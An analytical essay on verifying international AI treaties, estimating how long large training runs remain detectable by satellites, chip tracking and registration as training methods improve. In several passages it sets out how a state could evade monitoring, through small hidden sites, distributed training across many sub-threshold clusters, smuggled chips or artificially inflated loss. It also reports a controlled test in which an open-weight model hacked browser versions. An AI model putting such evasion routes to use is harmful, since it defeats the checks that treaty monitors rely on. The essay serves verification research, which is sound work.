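The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A state needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. Daley, who applies their argument to AI, writes that the conflict is worst when states cannot see enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. An AI data centre is such a place, because the same chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

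Even harmless-looking data can reveal a lot. A series of reports confirming that a laboratory followed the rules may show how often it starts a new experiment. Records of chips going out of service may show how reliable a country's computing is and where a shortage would do the most damage. The state under inspection also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records in ten years, with better AI to analyse them. Seismic monitoring reveals less, because a seismometer in another country can record an explosion without exposing how the bomb works.

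Daley expects this to set off a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and domestic critics in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. More powerful monitoring tools can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer to whether a run followed the rules from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information left the building. One way to do this is a cluster under divided control. Baker and colleagues mention another, suggested by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, in which human inspectors could volunteer to be physically isolated while they handle secret material. Daley admits that nobody knows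 whether filtering would hold up against a determined government. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on six narrow tasks, which is far less than a working treaty would require.

The severity of the conflict depends on what monitors want to know. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Baker and colleagues think that the location and ownership of data centres are much less sensitive than the models inside. Satellites already reveal many of the locations, so a government gives up little by declaring them. A rival would gain far more from knowing what the government's chips are doing, which nobody can see from outside.

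## How long large training runs will stay detectable

The largest AI training runs will probably become easier to detect from outside over the next few years, because developers keep using more chips. But a run that reaches any given level of ability will become harder to detect, because better methods will require less computation. The second trend limits outside monitoring more, since a state secretly breaking an agreement only needs a model good enough for some dangerous purpose, not the best model in the world.

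Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used in the largest runs was growing 4.5-fold a year. Its guess is that growth will slow to about 3.5-fold. At that rate, if chips deliver 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, the power needed for the largest run will grow about 2.2-fold a year (3.5/1.6). A developer whose largest run takes 145 megawatts today would need nearly 700 megawatts in two years. It might split the run among several sites, but each would still be large.

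A training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s, drawing about 145 megawatts, to finish in 100 days. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, and chips keep improving at their past rate, another developer could match the model with 30 megawatts in one year and about 6 megawatts in two. Six megawatts is below the level, roughly 10 megawatts, at which satellites may start to miss a facility.

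Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that soon after the leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices might have enough computing power to train such models themselves. Whether that happens depends on how fast training methods improve.

### Run times and the limits in draft treaties

The table shows how long runs of different sizes take if each H100-equivalent works at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, or 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements, each of which would ban training runs above a certain size. The last column lists each agreement beside its limit.

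| Size of run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents | Proposals that would ban anything larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | MIRI's draft agreement |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | *Building the Pause Button* |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | none |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* |

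Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a site near the limit of what satellites can find would need eight years to break the rule, so for now monitors could rely largely on outside observation. But the ban would permit the run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP described above, and more capable models every year as methods improved. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could break the rule in three days, and a site a tenth of the size could do so in a month, so monitors would have to know about nearly every chip from the first day.

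The two proposals with the highest ban thresholds include licences to fill the gap. Both would require a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and for data centres above a certain speed, which is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10¹⁸ in *Keep the Future Human*. About 100 H100s can reach the lower speed, and they draw only a hundredth of the power needed for satellites to detect a data centre reliably, so licensing at that level would depend on honest declarations or on records of who owns the chips.

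MIRI's draft also bans post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run, above a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could in principle reach that limit in seven hours. *Article IV*, a draft treaty with the same two bans, would require states to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it starts. The agency could inspect the training code, ask for copies of the unfinished model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

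The text also allows a technical secretariat to change the limits, which it would have to do often. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP has to drop to about 10²³ within two years to cover the same abilities, or to 10²² if the computation needed falls to a tenth each year.

### A formula for the time left

A rough estimate of how long outside detection will work needs four inputs:

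- *C*, the FLOP that a dangerous capability needs today
- *D*, the FLOP that a facility at the detection threshold can deliver in one run
- *a*, the factor by which the FLOP needed falls each year
- *h*, the factor by which computing per watt rises each year

After *t* years, the capability needs only C/aᵗ. A facility that draws the same power as before can by then deliver D × hᵗ. Outside detection stops being reliable after *T* years, when the two are equal:

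C / aᵀ = D × hᵀ

Solving for T gives

T = ln(C/D) / ln(a × h)

Suppose D is about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would perform in 100 days, C is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and h is 1.6. Then C is about 14.5 times D, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.67. If a is 3, the denominator is ln(4.8), or 1.57, and T is 1.7 years. If a is 10, the denominator is ln(16), or 2.77, and T is just under a year.

C and h are assumptions. Nobody has established how much training a given dangerous capability requires, and people don't agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough to count. The value of C used here corresponds to a very large run, so it suits a capability that only the leading developers have reached, and only recently. Training runs that produce a capability smaller models already have may no longer be detectable.

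Decoupling can weaken the signal of a nuclear test by a factor of about 70 at most, and that gain doesn't grow over time. At the rates above, better methods and chips would shrink the facility needed for a given capability by a factor of about 70 within one and a half to just under three years, and the facility would keep shrinking after that.

### How fast the computation needed is falling

Developers can estimate *a* by comparing their new methods with their old ones. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It knows from earlier runs how its 2025 methods improve with more computation, and it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The new methods are therefore about three times as efficient.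 Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and guesses that companies calculate them this way.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar ones. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues found a threefold gain a year, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed fourfold. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates a 6.3-fold gain a year, partly because it counts improvements in post-training. The highest figure is in the title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

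The lowest comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models with different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

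The table shows what each estimate implies for T, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Basis of the estimate | a | T |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained with public methods and data | 1.9 | 2.4 years |
| Computation for a fixed performance halves every eight months | 2.8 | 1.8 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 1.4 years |
| Estimate that includes post-training | 6.3 | 1.2 years |
| Rumoured gains inside companies | 10 | 1.0 year |
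| Highest estimate for catching up | 60 | 0.6 years |

The estimate of 60 looks too high, but it measures something close to what a monitor needs to know. A state that hides a run would mostly be catching up, which means reproducing an ability that somebody else has already reached. It can read the leader's papers and train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A commenter on the estimate accepts that the cost of reaching a fixed test score may fall 16- to 26-fold a year, but thinks this overstates the progress in methods, and also considers 3 too low for catching up. A value between 3 and 16 seems reasonable, which puts T between 1.7 years and about 10 months.

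Small developers may gain less from new methods than large ones do. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If many improvements work like this, an estimate of efficiency gains based on the largest runs is too high for a hidden site. The correction is probably small at the detection threshold, where a run can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could be large for a site with a hundred chips. This effect of scale may also partly explain the low result of Patel and Han, who trained their models with no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP.

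### Has progress sped up?

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that could mean *a* has risen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

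These rates can't go directly into the formula, because a bigger run lowers the loss just as a better method does. OpenAI also measured the loss on only a fairly small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but considers it possible.

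In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that was already available. On this account, much of the acceleration was a one-time gain. The explanation fits the timing of the jump, but gw reconstructed it from public remarks. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how much computation it used for each model.

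*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The formula, however, assumes that *a* stays constant. If *a* were 3 for the first year and 10 after that, T would fall from 1.7 years to 1.4.

### Changing the other inputs

The next table changes one of the other inputs at a time.

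| Change | T if a = 3 | T if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| The capability needs only 10²⁶ FLOP today | 8 months | 5 months |
| The capability needs 5×10²⁷ FLOP today | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Observers can find sites down to 1 megawatt | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |
| A state manages to hide a site of 100 megawatts | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| The hidden run lasts a year instead of 100 days | 11 months | 6 months |
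| Computing per watt rises 1.3-fold a year | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Computing per watt doubles each year | 1.5 years | 11 months |

The efficiency of chips and the assumption that they run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed hardly affect T. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* found that this share has risen only about 1.1-fold a year, and including the trend would shorten T by about a month if a is 3. The size of the capability and the skill of the observers affect T far more.

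Finding sites a tenth as large adds about a year and a half if a is 3, but only ten months if a is 10. Monitors would also have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures include only buildings already known to be data centres. Better satellites could therefore extend the period of detectability once or twice, but each further extension would cost more.

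Accepting a longer training run helps a cheating state less than the table suggests. If a is 3, a state could start a year-long run after 11 months and finish after 1.9 years. If it waited until the run would take only 100 days, it would finish about a month later. If a is 10, it would finish sooner by waiting than by starting the year-long run.

### Reasoning, small sites and copied models

The formula assumes that a dangerous capability comes from one large run in one place, but developers already make much of their progress in other ways.

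Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They learn to do this in post-training, through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. In Lorica's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's graph that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

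A monitor who watched only for larger pretraining runs would therefore have missed most of what changed at OpenAI in those years. Post-training uses many chips, but from outside it looks much like ordinary use.

Reasoning also lets users get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. This also takes chips, but not many. At 5 per cent of their maximum speed, 100 H100s running a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token could generate about two billion tokens a day, enough for about 20 of the attempts that AISI gave each model on its simulated company network.

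That number is rising quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did nearly 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, so it can't stand in for *a*, but it means that a small site with a good model becomes more useful every year.

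In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over many small sites, which train on different data and combine their results over the internet. This used to seem impractical because the chips in a data centre exchange data far faster than an ordinary internet connection allows. A researcher at MIRI reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well the approach would work at a larger scale. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the results exposed a loophole in its own draft agreement, which required states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could have cheated by using thousands of clusters below that limit.

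The simulator extrapolates to runs larger than anyone has tried, so the threat may be smaller than MIRI fears. If it is real, satellites won't help find the clusters, because each cluster of 16 chips draws about as much power as a few households can. Monitors have a better chance of noticing the chip purchases and technicians' visits to the sites, because a developer would need about 9,000 such clusters to match 145,000 H100s, even if splitting up the work lost nothing. But if the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, about 1,000 clusters would be enough after two years.

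Copying a model requires no training run. Many developers publish their models' parameters, and a thief may take those that are not published. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, whose parameters anyone can download. Working alone, the model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. For that level of hacking skill T is zero, since nobody has to train anything. An agreement that relied on watching training runs would need separate rules on publishing models and protecting them from theft.

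### Tracking chips instead of finding buildings

Monitors who can no longer find the buildings can try to track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. States would by default refuse to let chips, or the machines that make them, go anywhere else. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

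The supply chain makes this feasible. Besides TSMC and ASML, it depends on just three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years. Even after that, such a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

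Chip tracking has an advantage over satellites because it works at any scale: an inspector who follows each chip individually can follow a shipment of 100 as well as one of 100,000. A hidden developer who can't get new chips must use old ones, so h in the formula falls to 1. That alone only raises T from 1.7 years to 2.4 if a is 3, and from 1.0 to 1.2 if a is 10. The main benefit is that a developer without untracked chips can't start a secret run at all.

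Chips that have already left the factory are the weak point. About a million H100-equivalents may be unaccounted for, enough for nearly seven runs that each take 145,000 chips and 100 days. They probably have many owners, so no single developer could use them all. But if a is 3, the same million chips would be enough for about 60 such runs two years from now. The missing chips' share of the world total will shrink quickly once tracking starts, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. This helps little, because a secret run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total.

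Existing controls also let some chips through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, ten times the number at a site just at the detection threshold. If China joined a treaty, it would have reasons to stop this trade, but smugglers would still have other buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten's system also excludes consumer graphics chips, and they warn that training over slow connections could eventually move to those chips.

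Registering small clusters would cover many of the older chips. A cluster of 16 H100s can deliver about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year, so it needs five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This gives MIRI's registration limit a comfortable margin at first. But if a is 3, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take only about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year and a half, so the registration limit would have to be lowered along with the ban's threshold.

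MIRI has already tightened the limit to deal with distributed training. Its draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many sites, tens of thousands in all. It considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, given whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. This is convincing for a company in a country whose government wants to enforce the treaty, but a government that runs the sites itself can choose the technicians and delay the inspectors.

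### Slowing the research

Governments could also try to reduce *a* itself. Halving the pace of progress in methods, so that a one-year improvement took two years, would raise T from 1.7 years to 2.6 if *a* had been 3, and from 1.0 to 1.6 if it had been 10. If no new chips reached hidden sites either, T would be 4.9 years in the first case and 2.3 in the second. No other combination of measures considered here adds as much time without better detectors.

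A ban on large runs alone could have the opposite effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers barred from training larger models would still have every reason to look for better methods. Discoveries that nobody was allowed to use would accumulate, and if they leaked or a developer broke the agreement, progress could catch up very quickly. Larsen et al. still think a limit would do more good than harm, because the delay is valuable in itself, but they would much prefer one that also restricted research.

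Their article responds to Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss does not become more permissive as methods improve, because a model that predicts text too well breaks the rule however little computation it took. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could artificially raise a model's loss. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. That trick is easy to spot, but detecting subtler ones would require auditors who could read the training code and data.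 Outsiders also cannot measure the loss of a model that a company keeps to itself.

Limits on research would be even harder to check from outside. The largest models that Patel and Han trained took 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which a single H100 can perform in about seven hours. Monitors could not detect experiments that small. However, small experiments can't show whether a method works at full scale. If Davidson is right that many improvements help only in large runs, developers will need large runs to prove them, and a ban on those runs would also slow research. Nobody has measured by how much, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as a topic that still needs study.
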